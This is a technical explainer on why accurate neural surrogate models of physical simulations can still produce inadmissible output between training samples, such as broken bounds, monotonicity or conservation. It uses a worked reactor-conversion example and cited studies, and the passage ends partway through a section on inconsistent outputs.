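# Why accurate neural surrogate models can still give inadmissible output between their samples

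## Surrogate models and what counts as an admissible output

A surrogate model, also called an emulator or metamodel, is a fast approximation of something slow, expensive or bulky, such as a physical simulation, a relation measured in a laboratory or a table with millions of entries. A neural surrogate is a neural network trained on inputs and outputs of the original. The original is the reference, f, and the surrogate is g. Builders usually judge g by its average error on a sample of inputs. When users run it on other inputs, it can return a negative concentration, or a curve that falls where it should only rise. A surrogate is admissible if it satisfies every stated physical or logical property over the whole stated input region, which is a stricter requirement than a small average error.

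People usually build surrogate models for speed. In nuclear physics, a single run of a detailed model often takes hours or days on a computing cluster, and fitting the model's free parameters takes hundreds of thousands to millions of runs, according to *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* (Cook, 2026). A million one-hour runs, one after another, would take 114 years. Atmospheric chemistry has the same difficulty. *Emulating thousands of near-explicit chemical species with an actively trained neural operator* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a network built to imitate the Master Chemical Mechanism, a detailed account of how gases react in the lower atmosphere. The configuration it imitates links 6,068 chemical species through 18,490 reactions. The network takes the concentrations of 4,691 species and four physical conditions and predicts the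 next 30 minutes, minute by minute, in one call. It runs about 750 times faster than the solver on one processor core.

Such speedups are for the surrogate running on its own. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier chemistry emulator that was 80 to 130 times faster than its solver in isolation but sped up the chemistry part of a transport model by only 2 to 4.6 times when it ran inside that model. The reference runs and training also take computing time up front, which the builder recovers only over many calls.

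### Training and error measures

Training starts from an input region, often a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input. The builder draws inputs x₁, ..., xₙ from the region and runs the reference at each. Random draws leave gaps and clusters, and a regular grid needs too many runs as the number of inputs grows, so *Case for a unified surrogate modelling framework in the age of AI* (Semenova, 2025) points to designs such as Latin hypercubes and Sobol sequences, which spread the points more evenly. No design fills a large space. A starting state in the chemistry example has 150 numbers, and a grid with just two values for each would need about 10⁴⁵ runs. Liu and colleagues were limited to 10,000. They placed them near plausible atmospheric states and used disagreement among four parts of the network to choose which candidates to simulate. The resulting error was 31% lower than with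 random sampling of the whole space, leaving out the abrupt first five minutes of each simulation.

The network is a chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum alone and replaces a negative one by zero:

unit output = max(0, w₁x₁ + ... + wₖxₖ + b)

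Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer of a surrogate is usually a plain weighted sum. Since a ReLU has two straight pieces, the network computes a piecewise linear function. With a single input, its graph is a chain of straight segments joined at kinks. This structure does not guarantee that the output is positive or increasing.

An optimiser then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, most simply the mean squared error over the samples:

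loss = (1/n) Σ (g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))²

The review *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* (Giacomini and Díez, 2026) treats the whole task of building a surrogate as function approximation. It calls the loss the "approximation criterion", the rule that defines what ≈ means in f ≈ g. Here, f ≈ g means that the mismatch between f and g is small at n points. The loss does not depend on the value of g anywhere else.

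Builders keep some of the reference runs out of training and measure the error on these. Write eᵢ = g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ) for the error at test input i, m for the number of test inputs and f̄ for the mean of the reference outputs. Then

RMSE (root-mean-square error) = √(Σ eᵢ² / m)

R² (coefficient of determination) = 1 − Σ eᵢ² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

maximum error = the largest |eᵢ|

The RMSE has the units of the output, so readers need to know those units to interpret it. Liu and colleagues compute theirs on a rescaled logarithm of concentration, where 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 10% in the concentration itself. R² has no units and equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that always returns the mean. For the same errors, it is higher when the reference values are more widely spread. In the chemistry study, concentrations spanned more than ten orders of magnitude, and R² was 0.999 over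 some ten million predictions. Of these, 99.6% lay within a factor of about three of the reference, and the other 40,000 or so were further off. The maximum error is the error at the worst test input. It is only a lower limit on the largest error in the whole region, because a worse input may lie between the test inputs.

Predicting at a new input inside the sampled region is interpolation, and predicting outside it is extrapolation. Numerical analysts also use "interpolation" more strictly, for a function that equals the reference exactly at every sample. Giacomini and Díez recall that, for n distinct sample points on a line, exactly one polynomial of degree n − 1 does so. Without the restriction to such polynomials, infinitely many functions pass through the same points, and their values between those points can be quite different.

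Cook argues that a surrogate seldom obeys the conservation laws and symmetries of its reference merely by being accurate, since many processes with different conservation and symmetry properties can generate the same data. Cook adds that exact obedience often cannot be guaranteed, and asks instead for a measurable bound on how far an emulator breaks each law, one that tightens as the emulator and its training data grow. The argument is general and is not tested by experiment, but it assumes little beyond a finite number of samples. Common practice leaves a related gap. Under Semenova's framework, builders integrate physical, geometric and monotonicity constraints when they choose a model, but the evaluation checklist covers only predictive performance, distributional similarity and performance on the downstream task, not whether the finished model satisfies those constraints.

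### Writing a specification

To check a property, someone has to write it down. A specification is a list of properties, each with the input region on which it must hold and a tolerance. Its lines have the general form

for all x in X: c(x, g(x)) ≤ τ

where X is the region, c measures by how much an output breaks the property, and τ is the tolerance. One input with c above τ is enough to refute the line, and such an input is a counterexample. People who verify networks use several equivalent notations. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, splits each property into a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. *AutoSpec* (2024) restricts the inputs to boxes and the outputs to intervals, because current verification programs handle that shape efficiently.

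A small invented example, the conversion curve, shows the form at work. Let x be time in a chemical reactor, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let the output be the fraction of the starting material that has reacted. The reference is

f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x)

which climbs steeply at first and levels off at 0.993. In place of a trained network stands a formula that anyone can check by hand:

g(x) = f(x) + 0.02 sin(10πx)

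The samples lie at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The sine is zero at all eleven, so g interpolates f in the strict sense. The specification has two lines, both with tolerance zero:

1. For all x in [0, 1]: 0 ≤ g(x) ≤ 1.
2. For all x and x′ in [0, 1] with x ≤ x′: g(x) ≤ g(x′).

The fraction of material that has reacted must stay between 0 and 1, and it cannot decrease over time because the reaction is irreversible. The surrogate violates both conditions between its samples, although the reference solution satisfies them.

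Checking the first line requires looking at only one output at a time, while checking the second requires looking at two together. The number of outputs involved is the most useful way to sort properties because it determines what a test or a proof has to examine.

| What to inspect | Property | Breach c |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Bounds a and b | max(a − g(x), g(x) − b) |
| One output | Fractions that sum to one | abs(g₁(x) + ... + gₖ(x) − 1) |
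| One output, with its input | Balance of an element with nᵢ atoms in species i | abs(Σ nᵢ (gᵢ(x) − xᵢ)) |
| Two inputs | Never falls as one input rises | g(x) − g(x′), where x′ is larger in that input only |
| Two inputs | Symmetry under an operation S | abs(g(x) − g(Sx)) |
| Derivatives | Convexity, for one input | −g″(x) |
| Derivatives | Force F is the negative gradient of energy E | length of F(x) + ∇E(x) |
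| Logical rule | In states of kind A, never answer r | score of r minus the best other score, for x in A |
| Trajectory | A total M stays constant | largest abs(M(xₖ) − M(x₀)) over all steps k |

Conservation laws are the most common physical requirements for admissible output. Chemical reactions rearrange atoms without creating or destroying them, so the total carbon across all species must be the same before and after a step if nothing enters or leaves. *A nudge to the truth* (2024) uses this conservation of atoms as the requirement for models of atmospheric composition.

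A single output cannot violate monotonicity. Conversions of 0.96 and 0.97 are both admissible, and the fault appears only if the lower one belongs to the later time. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, call a condition that relates the outputs at several inputs a hyperproperty, and they show how to reduce it to the simpler kind, which concerns one input at a time. They run two copies of the network, use minimum and maximum operations to send the smaller input value to the first copy and the larger to the second, and place the requirement on the difference between the two outputs. Outside physics, Wurm (2026) points out in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that regulation in credit scoring and insurance pricing requires that a risk score not fall when a risk factor rises.

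A ReLU network is made of straight pieces, and its second derivative is zero on each one. A convexity test that evaluates g″ at sampled points will therefore pass every such network, including one that bends the wrong way at its kinks. A safer test requires the output at the midpoint of any two inputs to be at most the average of the outputs at those inputs. For molecules, the derivative condition links two outputs, because the forces must equal the negative gradient of the energy. If a model predicts the two separately and they don't satisfy this condition, atoms can travel round a closed path and return with more or less energy than they started with.

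A logical rule applies when the output is a choice. The textbook's example is a robot controller whose network should not predict "right" in any state with an obstacle to the robot's right. The network typically scores each move and picks the one with the highest score, so the rule becomes an inequality between scores. The specification must also define what happens in a tie.

Some properties concern a whole run. In closed-loop use, the surrogate's output helps determine its next input, so small violations can accumulate. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes a climate surrogate that advances the atmosphere by six hours per call and was run over 81 years, or about 118,000 calls. This surrogate conserves dry air mass and moisture exactly, but if each call instead added one part in a million to the mass of the air, the total would grow by roughly 12%. A per-step tolerance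 that looks strict can therefore permit an unusable trajectory, so the long run needs its own requirement. Liu and colleagues use a cruder trajectory criterion, counting a run as diverged once any rescaled value exceeds 3 in magnitude or is no longer finite.

The builder of a surrogate model has to choose the right property, and can then either guarantee it by building it into the model (a hard constraint) or encourage it with a penalty during training (a soft constraint).

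### When the specification is wrong

It helps to test the reference f against the same lines before testing the surrogate. If f fails, the data or the specification is wrong, and a data problem needs a different fix from a specification problem.

Numerical error can make reference data violate a valid physical law. Kuryla, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?*, examined datasets used to train surrogates for the forces between atoms. The forces came from density functional theory, an approximate quantum-mechanical method. Without an external field, the forces on all the atoms of a molecule must add up to zero. In the part of the ANI-1x dataset with the larger and supposedly better basis set, only 0.1% of the configurations had a net force below 1 meV/Å per atom. The share was 42.8% in AIMNet2, 60.8% in Transition1x and 98.6% in SPICE. The net forces in ANI-1x, AIMNet2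 and Transition1x came from an approximation that older versions of one program used to speed up its integrals, and they vanished when the researchers switched it off. The specification should therefore still require zero net force, even though a surrogate that meets this requirement will disagree slightly with its own training data. A small net force does not guarantee that the individual forces are accurate, because their errors can cancel in the sum. Many configurations with small net forces still had force errors above 1 meV/Å.

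When a line omits a term, the line itself is at fault. ERA5, a standard training set for weather surrogates, is a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by repeatedly correcting a forecast model towards observations. Each correction can add or remove air and moisture with no matching flow, so a budget that lists only the physical flows does not balance. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (2025) reports that FuXi-base, a model trained on ERA5, inherited a dry-air imbalance similar in size to the dataset's, on the order of 10¹⁴ kg. The builder has to decide whether g should imitate the dataset, corrections included, or the atmosphere. Watt-Meyer and colleagues made conservation exact in their model, even though one version is trained on ERA5. The chemistry surrogate raises a similar difficulty because it keeps only 4,691 of 6,068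 species. Atoms can pass into the omitted species, so a line that required an exact balance over the rest would be too strict.

An error tolerance can be finer than the noise in the reference data. Kuryla and colleagues recomputed the forces for 1,000 configurations from each of four datasets with tighter settings. The root-mean-square difference from the published values was 1.7 meV/Å for SPICE, 4.8 for AIMNet2, 26.9 for Transition1x and 33.2 for ANI-1x. Good general-purpose surrogates reach force errors of about 10 meV/Å. If a buyer accepted only models with an RMSE below 10 meV/Å on the ANI-1x sample, a surrogate that returned the recomputed forces perfectly would score 33.2 and fail. Rerunning a small part of the reference calculations with tighter settings is a fair way to find out how fine a tolerance can sensibly be.

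Zero tolerance causes a related problem. Wurm discusses the requirement that an output must not depend at all on a secret part of the input, and calls it the wrong specification for a trained model. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will fail the requirement, typically by a margin too small to matter. Users want the output not to depend appreciably on the secret, which Wurm shows is harder to check. Zero tolerance is reasonable for the conversion curve because its reference is a formula without noise.

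A condition can also cover a wider region than the law behind it. Suppose the conversion curve gains temperature as a second input, and its author extends "never falls" to both inputs. That is right for many reactions, but in a reversible reaction that gives off heat, a hotter reactor can end with less conversion, and the condition would then reject a correct surrogate. Some conditions hold only for a limited time. *Acceleration of horizontal numerical advection for atmospheric modeling through surrogate modeling* (2026) follows material that the wind carries across a map. After two and a half days, the total mass falls in both the learned solver and the reference solver because material leaves through the sides of the map, so "total mass stays constant" is a valid condition only until the material reaches the edge.

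The same solver shows what can happen when a specification leaves out a requirement. Its design conserves mass, but it sometimes predicts a change that would make a concentration negative, and a limiter then sets that concentration to zero. The matching increase in the neighbouring cell remains, so the total mass rises slowly early in the run. A specification that required only non-negative concentrations would not have caught this error. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* acknowledges that people cannot specify everything they want from a network and have to choose. For a surrogate that conserves mass by design, the specification should cover the total mass after every later correction.

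## What a low test error proves

For most surrogates, nobody can compute how well the specification holds over the whole region, so it is hard to tell how misleading a low test error can be. We can work out both by hand for the conversion curve.

### The conversion curve in full

The surrogate differs from its reference by 0.02 sin(10πx). The square of a sine averages 1/2 over whole periods, and the reference outputs have a variance of 0.0605 over the interval. On a large set of random test points, the error measures therefore come out close to

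RMSE = 0.02/√2 ≈ 0.014

R² = 1 − 0.0002/0.0605 ≈ 0.997

The maximum error is 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many builders would accept a surrogate with these figures.

The surrogate violates the first line of its specification near x = 0.85. There the sine equals 1 and the reference is 0.986, so the surrogate returns 1.006, which is more material than the reactor held at the start.

| x | Reference f | Surrogate g | |
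|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.982 | 0.982 | sample |
| 0.85 | 0.986 | 1.006 | above 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.989 | 0.989 | sample |
| 0.95 | 0.991 | 0.971 | lower than at 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 0.993 | 0.993 | sample |

The output stays above 1 from about x = 0.829 to x = 0.879, or 5% of the interval. For the second line, which forbids any fall, the slope decides:

g′(x) = 5 exp(−5x) + 0.2π cos(10πx)

Early on, the first term is large and g rises throughout. Later, the cosine term outweighs it and g falls on three stretches, from 0.476 to 0.531, from 0.660 to 0.744 and from 0.854 to 0.948, which together make up 23% of the interval. On the last stretch, the surrogate falls from 1.006 to 0.971 while the true conversion rises from 0.986 to 0.991.

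Neither fault appears at the eleven samples, where no output exceeds 1 and each is higher than the one before. Checking the specification at random test points would expose both. A hundred random inputs have a 99.4% chance of including at least one where g exceeds 1. If a thousand were sorted in increasing order, g would fall across about 230 of the neighbouring pairs. These checks take little computation because neither line of the specification involves f. The RMSE is computed at the same test points but doesn't show whether g meets the specification.

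A proven maximum error would limit how far the surrogate can violate the specification. If g is within ε of f everywhere and f is admissible, then g can leave the allowed range by at most ε and can fall by at most 2ε. For the conversion curve, that means tolerances of 0.02 and 0.04. With zero tolerance, g is guaranteed to respect the upper limit only where f is at least ε below it, and the reference comes within 0.02 of 1 for every x above 0.78. This argument requires the maximum error over the whole region, which the average error does not provide.

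### Average error and maximum error

If a surrogate has error E on a share p of the inputs and is exact elsewhere, its RMSE is E√p. An error of 1 on 0.02% of the interval therefore gives an RMSE of 0.014, the same as for the conversion curve. Such a surrogate could give a conversion of 0 when the reaction is nearly complete. A test with a thousand random points would have an 82% chance of missing the bad stretch, and the measured RMSE would then be zero.

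A low root-mean-square error (RMSE) also limits how often large errors can occur. The share of inputs with an error of at least t cannot exceed (RMSE/t)², provided the RMSE is the true value for the whole input distribution and not an estimate from a few points. With an RMSE of 0.014, at most 2% of inputs can have an error of 0.1 or more. An accurate surrogate therefore rarely makes large errors, but this limit cannot rule them out unless the RMSE is zero.

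In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 random samples of the one-dimensional function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). Its average absolute error was 0.0028, and its largest was 0.19, about 68 times the average.

They also prove that this gap can be very expensive to close. Suppose the reference is itself some unknown ReLU network with d inputs, L layers of width up to 3d and weights no larger than c. A method that guarantees an error below 1/1024 at every input, for every such reference, needs at least

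2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples. With 15 inputs, seven layers and c = 2, that is more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The result covers every training algorithm, including those that choose each new sample in the light of earlier ones. For a small mean squared error, the number of samples needs to grow only polynomially with d.

The theorem concerns the worst reference in a very large class. Berner and colleagues point out that a builder who knows more about f, for example that a low-degree polynomial approximates it well, can do much better. The theorem excludes a guarantee based on samples and the network's architecture alone.

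*An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap, 2026) notes that generalisation error is an expected value, so it measures the average error over the whole distribution. A network can generalise well in this sense and still have every failure of the conversion curve, whose average error on new inputs is small. Practitioners often answer that large networks generalise well even when they reproduce every training point. The paper acknowledges that models with enough parameters can do both, but their good generalisation is still only a small average error.

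Mhaskar and colleagues illustrate the difference with |cos x|^(1/4), a function with two sharp dips. The ordinary Fourier sum of degree 128 has the smallest mean squared error of all trigonometric sums of that degree, but it is within 0.0001 of the function at only 1.56% of points. A localised method of the same degree, designed to keep the error at a dip from spreading, reaches that accuracy at 56.25% of points. The Fourier sum is therefore less accurate than the localised method at most points, despite its smaller mean squared error.

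*A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation* (Wade and Teferra, 2026) gives an engineering example. Uncertainty propagation means running a model on many random inputs to find the spread of its outputs, so rare extreme outputs matter. The reference model computes the steady temperature of a two-dimensional region with a heat source described by four random numbers. Wade and Teferra built two datasets of 2,000 cases each, one mild and one with much hotter peaks, and tested every surrogate on 1,500 cases from each. The errors below are for surrogates trained on 400 cases.

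| Surrogate | Mild source: relative error | Mild source: maximum error | Strong source: relative error | Strong source: maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on reference solutions | 0.00044 | 15.9 K | 0.0017 | 60.0 K |
| Network trained on the heat equation | 0.00027 | 10.5 K | 0.00093 | 29.5 K |
| Neural operator (DeepONet) | 0.0025 | 26.9 K | 0.017 | 210.9 K |

The relative error is small partly because it is measured against the absolute temperature, which is 700 K at the edge of the region in every case. The heat source raises the temperature by much less, at most 83 K in the mild dataset. The best network's relative error of 0.00027 corresponds to an RMSE of roughly 0.2 K, but its maximum error is 10.5 K, about 50 times the RMSE and an eighth of the largest temperature rise.

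Ranking surrogates by average error can also favor the one with the larger worst error. Wade and Teferra recorded the largest error in each test case and averaged these over the strong dataset. The network trained on reference solutions had a slightly lower average than the one trained on the heat equation (1.70% against 1.89% of the largest temperature rise), but its worst single error was twice the other network's.

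Wade and Teferra's study is good evidence that averages hide large errors, but it provides little evidence about gaps between samples, because they trace all the significant errors to extrapolation. In the worst mild case, the true peak was 783 K but the hottest training case had reached only 766 K, and the network flattened the peak. Giving extra weight to the difficult training cases did not help. With 200 training cases from the strong source, it cut the maximum training error from 16.1 to 7.0 K but raised the maximum test error from 76.6 to 96.7 K.

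### Close values with the wrong slope

Even a proven bound on a surrogate's maximum error does not bound the error in its slope. If the error is a sin(kx), its size never exceeds a, but its slope reaches ak, and k can be as large as the surrogate's structure allows. For the conversion curve, a = 0.02 and k = 10π give a slope error of up to 0.63. The reference slope falls from 5 at the start to 0.034 at the end, so late in the reaction the error is large enough to reverse the curve's direction.

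A more accurate surrogate need not be better in this respect. Changing the error term to 0.002 sin(100πx), which has a tenth of the amplitude and ten times the frequency, lowers the RMSE to 0.0014 and raises R² to 0.99997. The output no longer exceeds 1, so the first line of the specification holds. But the slope error still reaches 0.63, and the curve still falls on about 23% of the interval.

Each fall is now at most 0.004, which may not matter to a user who only needs conversions, but the problem remains for anyone who needs the reaction rate, which is the slope. At the sample x = 0.9, the original surrogate has exactly the right value, but its slope is −0.57 where the true slope is 0.056, so the computed reaction runs backwards at about ten times the true speed. Molecular surrogates are vulnerable to the same error when they compute forces from the slope of a predicted energy.

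Slopes also matter when someone uses a surrogate in reverse, to find the input that produced a measured output. The reference reaches a conversion of 0.99 once, at x = 0.921. The surrogate reaches it at about 0.812, 0.898 and 0.995, so it gives three possible times for a measured conversion of 0.99.

Burman, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Inversion of Material Coefficients from Boundary Data via Finite Tests*, work out how accurate a surrogate must be for such reverse use. They infer the material inside a body from measurements on its boundary, using a neural surrogate instead of repeated simulations. They start from a stability condition on the simulation. Near a chosen material, two materials that differ by z must produce boundary responses that differ by at least z/c, for a fixed constant c.

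If the surrogate's values are then within δ of the simulation's throughout that neighbourhood, the surrogate adds at most a constant times δ to the error of the inferred material, which is the one in the neighbourhood that best fits the measurements. To ensure that the surrogate itself never gives two nearby materials the same response, Burman and colleagues require its derivatives to be within 1/(2c) of the simulation's. They state that training and validation mean squared errors do not by themselves certify δ, and they leave both conditions as assumptions for their own trained networks.

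The slope of the conversion curve f is never less than 0.034, so a surrogate whose slope error stays below 0.034 everywhere must also rise everywhere. Keeping the slope error that small at the original frequency would require an amplitude of about 0.001, a twentieth of the actual one. A builder who needs monotonicity can therefore set a target for the slope error, but has to measure slopes as well as values.

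### Samples and the space between them

*Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (Taylor, Louis and Mocko, 2025) includes the axiom that a surrogate is less faithful than the model it approximates. One of the reasons given is that every interval contains infinitely many inputs, so a finite sample always leaves an error at unsampled inputs. More samples usually reduce this error, but not always.

The classical counterexample is Carl Runge's, from 1901. His reference is

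f(x) = 1/(1 + 25x²)

on the interval from −1 to 1, a smooth hump with values between 0.04 and 1. Take eleven equally spaced samples and draw the polynomial of degree 10 through them. At x = 0.94 it returns 1.96, where the reference is 0.043. With 21 samples and degree 20, the largest error grows to about 60. The error at the samples is zero in both cases.

Polynomials come with an error formula that accounts for this. For n + 1 equally spaced samples with spacing h, Taylor and colleagues quote the bound

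|f(x) − p(x)| ≤ M h^(n+1) / (4(n+1))

where p is the polynomial of degree n through the samples and M is an upper limit on the size of the (n+1)th derivative of f. For Runge's function, M grows faster than the power of h shrinks, so extra samples make the bound worse.

By contrast, the conversion curve's eleventh derivative never exceeds 5¹¹, or about 49 million, so with h = 0.1 the error bound is 0.00001. The polynomial through those eleven samples is therefore within 0.00001 of the reference everywhere, which proves that it stays below 1. The surrogate g also has zero error at the eleven samples, but it is off by up to 0.02 between them. The guarantee for the polynomial depends on knowing its form and having a limit on the derivatives of f. A builder with a trained network and a large simulation seldom has either.

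### What a clean run of random tests proves

When nobody can bound the error mathematically, random tests of the specification still give a statistical limit. Suppose a share p of inputs violates the specification. The chance that n independent random tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so after n clean tests the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 3/n. For 99% confidence it is about 4.6/n.

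With n = 10,000, the bound is 0.03%. That may be good enough for a single report, but a surrogate inside a climate or traffic simulation may run a billion times, and a bound of 0.03% then allows up to 300,000 violations. A tester needs three billion tests without a violation to lower the bound to one expected violation per billion calls. That many tests can be feasible for properties such as limits and monotonicity, which can be checked by running only the fast surrogate, but not if every test also needs a run of the reference.

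Random tests can easily miss a small violation region when there are many inputs. A region that spans a tenth of the range of each of six inputs fills one millionth of the input box, and 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it. The 3/n rule still holds, since the true violation rate is far below 0.03%, but any user whose inputs fall inside the region will get inadmissible output.

The rule also depends on how the tester draws the inputs. Consecutive steps of one simulation are similar, so 10,000 steps from ten runs are weaker evidence than 10,000 independent inputs. If a builder retrains the surrogate after a failed test, the count starts again because the earlier clean results came from a different function.

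The more serious problem arises when the surrogate is used on a different distribution of inputs from the one it was tested on. On the conversion curve, 5% of uniformly random test inputs give outputs above 1. An operator deciding when to stop the reactor might ask only about times between 0.83 and 0.87, where every output exceeds 1. An optimiser searching for the highest conversion will settle on x = 0.854, where the surrogate exceeds the limit by the most.

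If no input is more than r times as common in use as it was in testing, the bound becomes 3r/n. If some inputs that occur in use could never have been drawn in testing, there is no bound. The same limits apply to an agreement rate, such as the share of sampled states in which a collision-avoidance network gives the same advice as the table it replaces.

### A bound for every input

A limit on steepness turns a finite sample into a statement about the whole region. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than Ld. Let f and g have constants Lf and Lg, and let xᵢ be the sample nearest to x, at distance d. Going from g(x) to f(x) by way of the sample gives

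|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ |g(x) − g(xᵢ)| + |g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)| + |f(xᵢ) − f(x)|

The first term is at most Lg·d and the last at most Lf·d. Hence

error at x ≤ error at the nearest sample + (Lf + Lg)·d

This holds for every x in the region where the constants apply. It involves no probabilities and requires no assumption about how users choose their inputs within that region.

On the conversion curve, both functions are steepest at x = 0, which gives Lf = 5 and Lg = 5 + 0.2π ≈ 5.63. No input is more than 0.05 from a sample and the sample errors are zero, so the error bound is (5 + 5.63) × 0.05 ≈ 0.53. This bound is almost useless, because the quantity itself only ranges from 0 to 1 and the true maximum error is 0.02.

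Much of the looseness in the bound comes from using one constant for the whole interval. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the slopes of f and g are at most 0.09 and 0.72 in absolute value, and the same argument gives a bound of 0.041. The rest comes mainly from adding the two slopes as if f and g always moved in opposite directions, although they mostly increase together. The slope of the difference g − f is at most 0.63, which would give a bound of 0.031 over the whole interval. For a real simulation, a limit on the slope of this difference is rarely available.

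A denser grid also tightens the bound, but the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose a builder uses a grid and Lg alone to find the highest output of g to within 0.001. Each grid point covers a distance of 0.001/5.63 on either side, so the interval needs about 2,800 points. With six inputs and the same constant, measuring distance by the largest change in any one input, the grid needs 2,800⁶ points, or about 5 × 10²⁰. At a billion evaluations per second, this would take nearly 16,000 years. Bounding the error against f to within 0.001 involves both constants and takes about 5,300 points for one input and 2 × 10²² for six, and the reference must be run at each point.

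Choosing the points more cleverly does not remove this growth in general. Berner and colleagues prove both lower and upper bounds on the number of samples needed, and both grow as (1/ε)^d for accuracy ε and d inputs. Their result applies to learning an unknown function from its values, as the builder has to do with f. But the builder also has the weights of g, and bound propagation uses them to enclose the outputs for a whole box of inputs at once, so the builder does not have to check g point by point.

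## How neural surrogates fail between samples

The conversion curve fails between its samples because its formula contains a sine wave, whereas trained networks fail because of the training procedure, the choice of inputs or the form of the output. Each cause produces symptoms that a builder can look for.

### Smeared fronts and thresholds

Almost any curve on an interval is a sum of waves with one, two, three or more cycles. Networks that learn by small weight adjustments usually reproduce the waves with few cycles long before those with many, a tendency researchers call spectral bias. Each adjustment changes weights that the network uses for many inputs, so correcting the output at one input also moves the outputs nearby. These corrections reinforce one another where the error has the same sign over a wide stretch, but mostly cancel where it changes sign rapidly.

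Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, estimates the size of the effect for smooth unit functions such as tanh. (PDEs are partial differential equations, the basis of most physical simulations.) Training removes an error with k cycles at a rate proportional to about 1/k², so ten times as many cycles take about 100 times as many steps. Duraisamy trained a four-layer network on

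f(x) = sin(2πx) + sin(6πx) + sin(14πx) + sin(30πx)

which contains waves of 1, 3, 7 and 15 cycles, all of the same height. The 15-cycle wave took 158 times as many training steps as the one-cycle wave. The 1/k² rule predicts 225, so it is roughly right here.

A sharp front needs many fast waves. Suppose the reference is a square wave that jumps from 0 to 1 in the middle of the interval and back at its end, and the surrogate has learned every wave up to 15 cycles and nothing faster. Its output then dips to −0.09 just before the jump and climbs to 1.09 just after it, over about 6% of the interval. R² is still about 0.97. Real training weakens the fast waves gradually instead of cutting them off, which makes the overshoot smaller, but the front is still too wide.

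In this failure, the error is concentrated where the reference is steepest and the surrogate's slope is too shallow. Duraisamy recommends reporting the error separately for low and high frequencies, along with the error in the slopes. High frequencies affect slopes more than they affect values, so the slope error makes it easier to see errors that are lost in the usual average.

A surrogate can also make fast waves too strong. Duraisamy ran a neural surrogate of a standard chaotic equation for many steps and compared the energy in each band of waves with the true energy. In the slowest band, the average discrepancy was between 20% and 53%. In the two fastest bands, the surrogate had at least 38 million times the true energy. The ratio is so large because the true energy there is almost zero, and the surrogate's energy never fell that low.

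Spectral bias does little harm if the reference is smooth. Diffusion removes fast waves from the true solution, and Duraisamy attributes part of the success of neural weather forecasts to training data already smooth at a resolution of 25 km. The bias can even help between samples. The eleven samples of the conversion curve can be fitted without a five-cycle sine, and a network that learns slow variation first would be unlikely to add one. Builders who know which fast waves matter can speed up learning by supplying them to the network as extra inputs. Widening the network leaves the 1/k² pattern roughly unchanged.

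### Averages of several valid outcomes

A surrogate's inputs sometimes do not determine the reference output. For example, a weather surrogate on a coarse grid receives only the average wind in each cell, and many finer wind patterns share the same averages. The training data then contain nearly identical inputs with different outputs.

Suppose a fuel mixture ignites in half of the cases that look the same to the surrogate (output 1) and fails to ignite in the other half (output 0). The average squared error of an answer g is

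½(g − 0)² + ½(g − 1)²

which is smallest at g = 0.5, a half-ignited state that never occurs. In general, the squared error is smallest at the mean of all the outcomes that are compatible with the input. Duraisamy stresses that this mean is the correct solution of the training problem, so better training only brings the surrogate closer to it. No network can recover information that its inputs have discarded.

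Averaging preserves bounds, a fixed total mass and the property that a curve never falls. For example, if every possible outcome lies between 0 and 1, so does their mean. Averaging does not preserve either-or rules or relations that involve squares or products. A wind of 10 m/s from the east and one of 10 m/s from the west each have 50 joules of kinetic energy per kilogram of air, but their average is zero wind, which has no kinetic energy. If a front sits at x = 0.4 in half of the cases and at 0.6 in the others, the mean has a flat step at half height between the two positions.

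Averaging and spectral bias both blur the output. A builder can tell them apart by training longer, which gradually sharpens a front smeared by spectral bias but not one blurred by averaging. Another test is to rerun the reference with the surrogate's inputs fixed, changing only details the surrogate doesn't see. If the outputs differ widely, the surrogate will average them. Generative models avoid the blur by drawing one possible outcome at random, but Duraisamy points out that a realistic draw may not be the outcome that actually follows.

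### Outputs that contradict each other

A surrogate with several outputs is usually trained with a separate loss term for each. These terms don't make the errors cancel when the outputs have to satisfy a joint constraint. For example, if three fractions should sum to one and have independent errors of about 0.01, their sum will typically be off by about 0.017, even if each fraction is between 0 and 1.

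Energies and forces can disagree in the same way. Learned interatomic potentials predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and most compute the forces from the slope of that energy. Parackal, Armiento and Trybel (2026) note in *Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic potentials* that a potential called ORB predicts the forces directly instead. This makes it much faster but non-conservative, meaning its forces need not be the slope of any energy.

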